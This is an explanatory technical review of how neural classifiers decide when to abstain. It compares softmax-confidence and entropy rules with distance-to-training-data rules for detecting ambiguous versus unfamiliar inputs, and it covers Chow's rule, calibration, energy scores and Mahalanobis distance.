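# Distance-based and probability-based abstention in neural classifiers: which detects unfamiliar inputs and which detects ambiguous ones

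## Ambiguous inputs, unfamiliar inputs and the decision to abstain

A neural classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as an image of a handwritten digit to one of the ten numerals. An ordinary classifier always returns an answer, but one that can abstain may withhold its prediction and leave the case to a person or another system. Researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option, and it matters most where a mistake does more harm than a delay, as in medical diagnosis. Some rules for when to abstain use the probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes, and others use the distance between the input and the training data.

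A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 and a picture of a shoe, both given to a digit classifier, show why both families of abstention methods exist. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses nearly the same pair, with a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The scrawl is an ambiguous input. The training data contained plenty of 1s and 7s, but the image itself makes more than one class plausible, so either answer will often be wrong. The shoe is an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input, which means it is unlike the training data, and all ten possible answers are wrong.

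Abstaining is sensible in both cases, but the next step differs. For the scrawl, a second reader may recognise the handwriting, or a sharper scan may show the crossbar of the 7. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, collects both remedies from earlier work, as asking other experts and obtaining more precise information. Neither helps with the shoe, since no expert can say which digit it is. If shoes will keep arriving, somebody has to gather labelled pictures of them and add a class. A catch-all "unknown" class can't be added in advance because, as Dalitz (2009) explains in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, the training data contain no information about how unknown things are distributed.

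Confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones wastes labelling effort. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) used a classifier's uncertainty scores to choose which images a human should label from a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 deliberately ambiguous ones. Training began with 20 labelled digits, and each round added the five images with the highest score, up to 300. When the score was entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, test accuracy peaked at 50%. When the score was how sparse the training data was around the image, accuracy reached 70% with 240 labels, though the same kind of score did much worse on an older network design.

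### From image to prediction

The classifier that Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, studies is a typical one, a network with about 11 million weights that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. Its layers turn each photograph into a vector of 512 numbers, the features. The last layer computes ten weighted sums of the features, one per class, and these raw class scores are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

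$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that largest probability is the confidence.

A digit classifier works in the same way. Suppose the scrawl gets a logit of 4.0 for "1", 3.8 for "7" and 0 for each of the other eight digits (invented but plausible numbers). The exponentials are 54.6, 44.7 and eight 1s, which add up to 107.3. Dividing by that total gives a probability of 0.51 for "1", 0.42 for "7" and less than 0.01 for each remaining digit. The classifier would return "1" with a confidence of 0.51. For a clean 7, with a logit of 9 for "7", 3 for "1" and 0 for the rest, it would return "7" with a confidence of 0.997.

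The classifier also computes features, ten logits and ten probabilities for the shoe. The probabilities sum to one, and none of that total is reserved for "not a digit". Dalitz objects that any reject option based on class probabilities alone assumes that the list of classes is complete. An unusually large distance to the nearest training example is a more direct sign that a class is missing. An abstention rule can therefore use either the probabilities or the features. A probability rule abstains when confidence is too low or entropy too high. A distance rule abstains when the features lie too far from those of the training data, or where training features are too sparse.

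### Scores, thresholds and what they cost

Either kind of rule boils down to a score and a threshold. In Gogulapati's convention a higher score means a prediction more likely to be wrong, so that one minus the confidence is a score, and so is a distance. The classifier acts, meaning that it returns the predicted class, when the score $s$ is at most the threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it abstains. Two quantities describe the outcome on $N$ inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. With $e_i = 1$ for a wrong prediction and $e_i = 0$ for a right one,

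$$C(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}}.$$

If the classifier abstains on everything, selective risk is undefined. It is not zero.

The table uses ten invented inputs to show how coverage and selective risk change with the threshold. The inputs are listed in order of decreasing confidence, and the last two columns give these values when the threshold equals that row's score.

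| Input | Confidence | Score (1 − confidence) | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.14 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.22 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.34 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
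| 9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

With the threshold at 0.49, the classifier acts on everything and is wrong three times in ten. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 makes it abstain on three inputs, two of them mistakes, and the risk falls to 14%. This trade-off between coverage and accuracy is central to the subject. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts that El-Yaniv and Wiener set out its theory in 2010, and that Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in 2017, using confidence as the score. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), increasing either coverage or accuracy reduces the other. This is usually true, but not always. Lowering the threshold from 0.22 to 0.09 discards two correct answers, keeps the mistake on input 4, and raises the risk to 20%.

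Each threshold gives a different pair of numbers, so researchers also evaluate the score without choosing a threshold, usually with AUROC. This is the probability that a random input that should be flagged gets a higher score than a random input that should not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table has three mistakes and seven correct predictions, which make 21 pairs of one mistake and one correct prediction. The mistake has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76.

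AUROC measures error detection if the inputs that should be flagged are those the classifier gets wrong, and detection of unfamiliar inputs if they are those from outside the training distribution. An abstention score can do well at one task and badly at the other. AUROC is also calculated without choosing a threshold, so it doesn't show how often a classifier will abstain.

### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

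The earliest theory of abstention dealt only with ambiguous inputs. Chow (1957, 1970) established the rule of abstaining when the most probable class is not probable enough, assuming that all classes and probabilities were known beforehand. Dalitz observes that ambiguity is the only reason to abstain under that assumption. The assumption soon failed in real recognition systems. A system that reads Chinese text will encounter rare characters missing from its training set, and one that reads old prints will encounter fragments of broken characters that belong to no class.

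Dubuisson and Masson drew the distinction in 1993. They renamed Chow's option the ambiguity reject and added a distance reject for patterns so far from the training patterns that they probably belong to none of the classes. Markou and Singh reviewed the distance side in 2003 under the name novelty detection, and "novelty" has largely remained the term. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) organises its survey around ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. It lists as novelty situations missing by chance from the training set, inputs built to fool the classifier, faulty sensors, and gradual drift in the data. Schuster calls the two kinds ambiguity abstention and outlier abstention.

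Hendrickx and colleagues also relate each kind of rejection to where the rejection rule sits in the system. A filter placed before the classifier that shares no information with it can only compare the input with the training set, so designers typically use it only to reject novel inputs. A rule can reject ambiguous inputs once it has access to the classifier's output.

In the survey, ambiguity covers overlapping classes but also errors that arise because the model is too simple, such as a straight boundary between classes that a curve would separate. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) also counts mislabelled training examples as a cause of ambiguity. It uses conformal prediction, which returns the set of all labels that remain credible at a chosen error level. In a two-class problem, a set with both labels is an ambiguity rejection and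 an empty set is a novelty rejection.

As the permitted error level rises, labels drop out of the prediction set. An input whose two labels differ in credibility is therefore classed as "ambiguous" while both labels remain, receives a definite prediction when one remains, and is classed as "novel" when none remains. The kind of rejection can thus depend on the permitted error level as well as on the input.

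### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the literature describes this contrast as one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gave the wording that most later work repeats. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observations, which more data does not remove, while epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which enough data does remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a coin toss, whose outcome is uncertain in the aleatoric sense. A person may be just as unsure whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary can settle it.

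It is natural to match ambiguous inputs with aleatoric uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs with epistemic uncertainty, and some experimental evidence supports this. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a network on growing portions of a digit dataset that included ambiguous images. With more data, the test images became more familiar, as measured by the density of training features around them, but the ambiguous images remained ambiguous and softmax entropy stayed roughly the same.

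The match is only approximate, because it depends on what counts as "data". More scrawls of the same quality will not settle whether this one is a 1 or a 7, but a better image of it might. More generally, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap when the classifier has one measurement can separate completely when it has a second. Whether ambiguity counts as irreducible therefore depends on what one is allowed to change. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing about engineering risk in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, accept this and call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, and aleatoric if not.

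A million more handwritten digits would not reduce a digit classifier's uncertainty about a picture of a shoe. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point with a toy problem. Every training input sits at position 0, where the label is a coin flip. At position 1, the label equals a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The uncertainty about a label at position 1 is log 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), and the field's standard measure counts all of it as epistemic. More data from position 0 cannot reduce this uncertainty, but one observation at position 1 removes it. More data therefore removes uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs only if the data come from the right place, which for the digit classifier means pictures of shoes.

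Hendrickx and colleagues classify the errors of an over-simple model under ambiguity, whereas Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty about the right type of model as epistemic, so the two sets of terms divide this case differently. Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one that predicts "yes" with certainty and one that predicts "no" with certainty. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models remaining, it is close to zero. If it means distance from the training data, the definition that distance rules use, the answer depends on how much data lay nearby.

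In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) conclude that the field uses the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many distinct quantities. A comparison of many methods, cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, gives this some support. Estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they often carried the same information. The terms "ambiguous" and "unfamiliar" have the advantage of describing inputs without implying what any score measures.

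### Inputs that are both, and mistakes that are neither

Strictly, an input far outside the training distribution cannot be ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty only has meaning for inputs that the data source could produce, because other inputs have no true distribution of labels. If a classifier was trained on digits, it makes no sense to ask whether a shoe is more of a 1 or a 7. But familiarity comes in degrees, and an input can be familiar in one respect and unfamiliar in another. A scrawled digit from a new scanner, for example, can be ambiguous because it could be a 1 or a 7, and unfamiliar because it has a grey background that no training image had. A better scan might fix both problems or only one.

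Most inputs are neither ambiguous nor unfamiliar. A clean 7 from the usual scanner gives no reason to abstain, and the classifier usually gets it right, but it can still be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two test photographs from ImageNet, a large standard image collection, that the network EfficientNet misclassified. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other "stone wall" with 88%. A photograph like these need not be hard for a person to name or unlike the training images. The network's decision boundary may instead be in the wrong place.

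*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) proposes a separate category, accuracy rejection, for any input that the classifier cannot accept without accuracy falling below a required level, whatever the cause. This is the right goal, but the rule still needs a score that separates mistakes from correct predictions. The classifier gets input 4 in the table wrong with a confidence of 0.95, and a threshold strict enough to exclude that input leaves the classifier acting on three inputs out of ten.

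## Abstaining on softmax confidence or entropy

The cheapest scores for separating mistakes from correct predictions come from the softmax probabilities, which the classifier computes anyway. For $K$ classes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the confidence and the entropy are

$$p_{\max} = \max_k p_k, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k .$$

The confidence rule sets a threshold on $p_{\max}$, and the entropy rule sets one on $H$. With ten classes, confidence ranges from 0.1 to 1 and entropy from 0 to ln 10, about 2.30 nats. The scrawl has a confidence of 0.51 and an entropy of 1.06, while the clean 7 has a confidence of 0.997 and an entropy of 0.03, so either score easily separates the two images.

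With two classes, the confidence and entropy rules are interchangeable, because entropy falls steadily as the larger probability rises from 0.5 to 1. With more classes they can disagree, because entropy also depends on how the probability outside the top class is spread. Suppose a digit classifier gives one image a probability of 0.5 for each of two digits and almost nothing for the other eight. It gives a second image 0.6 for one digit, 0.05 for each of eight others and almost nothing for the last. The first image has lower confidence (0.5 against 0.6) but also lower entropy (0.69 against 1.50). A confidence threshold of 0.55 makes the classifier abstain only on the first image, and an entropy threshold of 1 makes it abstain only on the second.

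The choice between confidence and entropy usually matters little over a whole test set. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed confidence as the baseline for later methods to beat. The paper also tested the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which equals $\ln K - H$ and so ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. The results were close to those for confidence. When Pearce and colleagues tested both scores on unfamiliar images, entropy did slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.884 against 0.877 for confidence.

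The confidence rule is also called softmax response. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes a version that sets the threshold from a target error rate and keeps the error below that target with a chosen probability. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced top-5 error on ImageNet to 2% at 60% coverage by thresholding softmax scores. A prediction counts as a top-5 error only if the true class is not among the five most probable classes.

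### Chow's rule

The theoretical case for the confidence rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a mistake cost 1, a correct answer cost nothing and an abstention cost $c$. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$, which a softmax output may or may not match. If the classifier returns class $k$, it is wrong with probability $1 - \eta_k(x)$, so its best answer is the most probable class, and the expected cost of acting is $1 - \max_k \eta_k(x)$. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the input. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

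$$1 - \max_k \eta_k(x) \le c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \max_k \eta_k(x) \ge 1 - c .$$

At equality, the two choices have the same expected loss. Soen (2025) notes in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* that the proof needs little more than this comparison. The total expected loss is an average over inputs, so making the choice with the lower expected loss for each input minimises the total.

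If abstaining is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the classifier should answer only when the top class has a true probability of at least 0.8. If abstaining is half as bad, the threshold drops to 0.5. Assuming its softmax probabilities are true, the classifier should then return "1" for the scrawl, even though it will be wrong almost half the time. With ten classes, the top probability can never fall below 0.1, so the classifier should never abstain if abstaining is more than 0.9 times as bad as a mistake.

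The cost of abstaining, $c$, can be hard to set because, for example, a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared Chow's formulation with two that don't need $c$. One maximises coverage subject to a limit on selective risk, and the other minimises selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts an input if the expected cost of acting on it is below a threshold. The formulations differ only in how they set the threshold and in whether they need to choose randomly among inputs exactly at it. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order as their expected cost of acting is therefore enough, even if its values aren't probabilities.

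Entropy has a similar justification under a different measure of cost. Suppose the user receives the full list of probabilities, and acting costs $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. This is the log-loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. The expected cost of acting then splits into two parts, as Soen's analysis shows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_Y\right] = \sum_k \eta_k \ln \frac{\eta_k}{p_k} \; - \; \sum_k \eta_k \ln \eta_k .$$

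The first sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and measures how far the softmax probabilities are from the true ones. The second is the entropy of the true probabilities. If the softmax probabilities are exactly right, the divergence is zero and the best rule is to abstain when entropy exceeds a threshold. When the classifier instead returns a single class and all mistakes are equally bad, confidence is the right score. In the example above, the classifier is wrong half the time on the image with the two-way tie and 40% of the time on the other image, even though the other image has higher entropy.

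### Why training makes softmax register ambiguity

Chow's rule requires the true class probabilities, which are unknown, but standard cross-entropy training pushes the softmax outputs towards them. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average log-loss on the labelled examples. In the split above, the entropy of the true probabilities does not depend on the weights, so training can lower the expected loss only by shrinking the divergence, which reaches zero when $p_k = \eta_k$ for every class.

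A training set might contain many similar-looking scrawls, 55% labeled "1" and 45% labeled "7". A network that assigns these labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an average loss of 0.69 on the scrawls. If it assigns 0.99 and 0.01 instead, its loss falls slightly on each 1 but rises to 4.6 on each 7, and the average loss rises to 2.08. Training to reduce the loss therefore keeps confidence low on inputs with conflicting labels, so the probability rule abstains on similar ambiguous inputs at test time.

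The argument depends on having plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit the true probabilities without memorising individual labels. In practice, each scrawl usually appears once with one label, and a large network can reduce its training loss by predicting that label with near certainty. Its confidence on new images then tends to be too high.

### What miscalibration does to the rule

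A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) describes. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

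Overconfidence is common but not universal. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives memorisation by large models as the usual explanation, but cites a proof that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is overconfident even with plenty of data. It also reports that recent networks, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

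A miscalibrated classifier may use the wrong threshold for abstaining, or its confidence may rank predictions badly. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining a loss of 0.2, so that Chow's threshold is 0.8, but predictions with a softmax confidence of 0.8 are right only 65% of the time. Acting on them gives an average loss of 0.35, so the classifier acts too often. If accuracy reaches 80% only at a softmax confidence of 0.93, raising the threshold to 0.93 fixes this, and labelled test data are enough to find that value. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show that confidence can rank predictions well even when its values are inaccurate. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong, yet confidence separated its mistakes from its correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.97. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100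 classes, the AUROC was 0.93 and 0.87.

Errors in the ranking are harder to repair. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that recalibrating confidence with a monotone function does little for selective classification because it rarely changes the ranking of inputs. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A classifier that gives every input a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated by the binned measure, but its confidence can't be used to choose which predictions to withhold. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that confidence is the optimal score if it equals the probability of being right for each individual input, which is a stricter condition than binned calibration.

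The most common recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant $T$ before softmax. A value above 1 lowers confidence. With more than two classes, scaling can also change how confidence ranks inputs. In the earlier pair of images, setting $T = 2$ leaves the tie at 0.50 but lowers the other image from 0.60 to 0.30, because probability moves from its one large class to the eight small ones. The confidence rule then ranks the two images in the same order as the entropy rule. Heng and Soh also tested the gap between the two largest logits, which generally did better than confidence in their experiments. Temperature scaling cannot change how this gap ranks inputs, because it divides every gap by the same number.

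Overconfidence may also differ from class to class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds worked better on remote-sensing images, but they only help if the errors in the probabilities differ between classes.

### What the loss leaves open

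Cross-entropy training constrains the probabilities only where there are training examples, so it never penalizes the digit classifier for a confident answer on a shoe. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem offer this as a simple explanation for confident mistakes and measure the effect with a network that classifies faces as male or female. They trained it on people aged 18 to 59 and tested it on that age group and on younger and older people. Label error rose from 2.8% on the familiar ages to 14.7% on the others. Mistakes made with at least 99% confidence were 12 times as likely on unfamiliar faces.

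Recalibration helped mainly on familiar data. Li and Hoiem chose the temperature using faces from the training age group, which reduced the calibration error by 73% for that group but by only 20% for other ages. The faces of other ages were only mildly unfamiliar, since each still belonged to one of the two classes. A shoe belongs to neither class, so it has no correct label against which to calibrate confidence.

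The softmax formula also discards information that might reveal such an input. Adding a constant $a$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^a$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + a}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Softmax confidence and entropy depend only on the gaps between logits. In a two-class problem, logits of (1, 0) and (10, 9) both give a confidence of 0.73 and the same entropy, even though the first input may have matched neither class and the second may have matched both strongly. A gap of 10 is enough to give a confidence of 0.99995.

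### Confidence far from the training data

In many networks those gaps grow without limit as the input moves away from the data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is the function $\max(0, t)$, which many networks apply between their layers. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so a network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear too. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each one every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

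Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and enter it again later. Since there are only finitely many of them, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on the logits are

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k ,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region and $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is the slope of logit $k$ along the ray. Let $k$ be the class with the steepest slope. Its lead over any other class $l$ is $\alpha \langle v_k - v_l, x \rangle + a_k - a_l$, which grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and its softmax probability is

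$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} \exp\left(-\alpha \langle v_k - v_l, x \rangle - a_k + a_l\right)} .$$

Every exponential shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1. With two classes, a slope difference of 0.5 and no constant terms, confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues rule this out for almost every direction by assuming that no two classes share the same $v$ within a region, which is a very weak condition for a trained network. The proof depends on piecewise linearity, so it covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLUs but not transformers, whose attention layers multiply activations together.

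No finite temperature removes the problem, because a gap that grows without limit still does so when divided by a constant. Raising the confidence threshold also fails, because confidence exceeds any threshold below 1 somewhere along the ray. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose class scores are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from all the training points, these functions approach zero, so the scores become nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$.

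The theorem concerns inputs whose values can grow without limit, whereas pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how far the effect carries over. For random noise images, they searched for the smallest multiplier that produced 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and each of the four ordinary networks tested still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. High confidence on meaningless images is therefore possible within the normal range of pixel values, at least for images constructed to produce it.

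They also trained networks to spread probability evenly over the classes on noise images, including the worst cases near each one. This raised the median multiplier for the digit network from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The theorem still applies to the retrained networks.

### Why confidence still detects many unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence can detect unfamiliar inputs better than chance. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it was usually even more confident on real digits, and the AUROC for telling them apart was 0.90. Results on text were more uneven. When a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* received sentences from weblogs, a fairly similar source, the AUROC was only 0.61.

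Pearce and colleagues try to explain why softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images so well when it has no obvious mechanism for doing so. They accept the theorem but question its relevance to images. Scaling up the values of a training example is the most obvious way to make an outlier in a two-dimensional plot, but it is an odd way to make one from an image, because pixel values are bounded and a digit with brighter pixels is arguably still a digit. They take "far from the training data" to mean pictures of something else, and they find two properties of trained networks that lower confidence on such pictures.

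One is the arrangement of the last layer. Each class has a weight vector $w_k$, and its logit is the product of that vector with the features $f$:

$$z_k = \|w_k\| \, \|f\| \cos\theta_k ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two. In trained networks the weight vectors have similar lengths and spread out roughly evenly, and the features of each class form a cluster along that class's vector. Confidence is high near the clusters and low in the large spaces between them, so there is plenty of room for an unfamiliar input to land somewhere with low confidence.

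Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement matters by freezing the last layer's weights in several configurations and training the rest of a small convolutional network around them. The network learned three classes of handwritten digits, and pictures of clothing served as unfamiliar inputs. Test accuracy was around 99.5% for every configuration, but the AUROC for detecting clothing was high only when the weights were evenly spread or the last layer was left free to learn. A poor arrangement can therefore make a classifier much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs without making it less accurate. The experiment is small, with three classes and one unfamiliar dataset, but it changes the arrangement directly rather than relying on a correlation.

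An even arrangement helps only if unfamiliar inputs actually land between the clusters. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to filtering. The layers of a deep network learn to respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes, such as the crossbar of a 7, and to discard everything else. A shoe has few of these patterns and rarely has them in the usual combinations. Its feature vector therefore tends to be shorter, and to point less directly along any class's weight vector. A shorter vector shrinks all the logits together, just as a higher temperature does. If the weights spread evenly, a less familiar direction lowers confidence as well. Their simplified model combines the two effects:

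$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left(-\|f\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \max_k \cos\theta_k\right)\right)} .$$

For ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 that points along a weight vector gives a confidence of 0.9999. A feature vector of length 4 whose cosine with the weight vector is 0.5 gives 0.56. The formula assumes weight vectors of length 1 in an idealised arrangement, so it predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

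In a more direct test of filtering, a network trained on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels received about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence had visible traces of the corresponding digits. Filtering can also fail when an unfamiliar input happens to contain features of a class the network has learned. A network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently detected ankle boot features in handwritten digits and classified the digits as boots with high confidence.

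Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of failure contributes. They trained a ResNet18 on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.884, which is 0.116 short of perfect. A score based on how sparse the training features are around the input reached 0.926. They attribute the 0.042 improvement to ambiguity in the training data and to unfamiliar inputs whose features lay away from the training data but where the network was still confident. They attribute the remaining 0.074 to unfamiliar inputs with the same features as familiar ones, which no score computed from those features can detect. This split depends on an accurate density estimate, because any error in the estimate is counted as overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features.

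Their result is compatible with the theorem. The theorem shows that confident answers exist in almost every direction in input space, while the experiments show that ordinary photographs of other things don't usually produce them. Hein and colleagues' measurements support both points. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, and confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85. When they searched near noise images for the most confident answer, average confidence rose to 1.00.

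An abstention rule can perform poorly even with an AUROC of 0.85. At a threshold where the same network acted on 95% of familiar images, it also acted on 78% of the house numbers. Pearce and colleagues add that their account applies to unrelated datasets and to training data with little ambiguity. When many training images are ambiguous, low confidence is normal for familiar inputs, so it no longer distinguishes unfamiliar ones.

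### Scores that keep the size of the logits

Two variants skip the normalisation that discards the overall level of the logits. The maximum-logit score is simply the largest logit, and a low value counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which uses all the logits:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k} .$$

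Here high energy is the sign of unfamiliarity. The scores are closely related, because the logarithm of softmax confidence is the sum of the energy and the largest logit:

$$\ln p_{\max} = E + \max_k z_k .$$

A familiar input tends to have a large maximum logit and a low energy, which partly cancel when added to give log confidence. Logits of (1, 0) and (10, 9) both give a confidence of 0.73, but their energies are −1.31 and −10.31. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier had confidences of 1.00 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

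Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. The cross-entropy loss cannot do this directly, because adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the loss. A more convincing explanation for the lower energy is that familiar inputs have longer feature vectors, which produce larger top logits.

Keeping the size of the logits improved detection on average. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six unfamiliar datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The network wrongly accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar images with confidence and 33% with energy. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets, textures and house numbers. The argument about rays also applies to energy. Wherever the largest logit keeps rising along the ray, energy keeps falling, and the input appears more and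 more familiar.

The maximum logit and energy are also much less useful than confidence for detecting ambiguous inputs. For example, a clear input might have logits of (10, 0) and a tied one (10, 10). Confidence is 0.99995 for the clear input and 0.5 for the tie, so Chow's rule abstains on the tie whenever the penalty for abstaining is less than half the penalty for a mistake. The maximum logit is 10 for both inputs. The energy is −10.00 for the clear input and slightly lower, −10.69, for the tie, so a rule that abstains on high energy would abstain on the clear input first.

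## Abstaining on distance to the training data

A distance rule ignores the logits and compares an input's features with those of the training examples. The simplest version stores one centroid per class, which is the average of the feature vectors of that class's training images. At test time, the score is the distance from the input's features $f$ to the nearest centroid:

$$s = \min_k \|f - \mu_k\| .$$

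A clear 7 should land near the average 7 and get a low score, while a shoe should land far from all ten averages.

To set the threshold, the designer holds out some familiar images from training, say 1,000 digits, and sorts them by score. If the threshold is the 950th smallest score, the classifier acts on 95% of them. This procedure doesn't need pictures of shoes, but without them it can't show how many shoes the rule will catch. The digits must be held out because training tends to pull the features of the training images closer to their class than those of new images. With a threshold set on the training images, the classifier would abstain on too many new digits.

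### What the covariance does

Plain distance treats all directions in feature space alike, even though familiar features may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, corrected for this with the Mahalanobis distance. Besides the centroids, their method stores a covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around the centroid of their own class:

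$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} (f_i - \mu_k)(f_i - \mu_k)^{\top} .$$

All classes share this matrix. The score is the squared distance to the nearest centroid after rescaling by its inverse:

$$M(f) = \min_k M_k(f), \qquad M_k(f) = (f - \mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f - \mu_k) .$$

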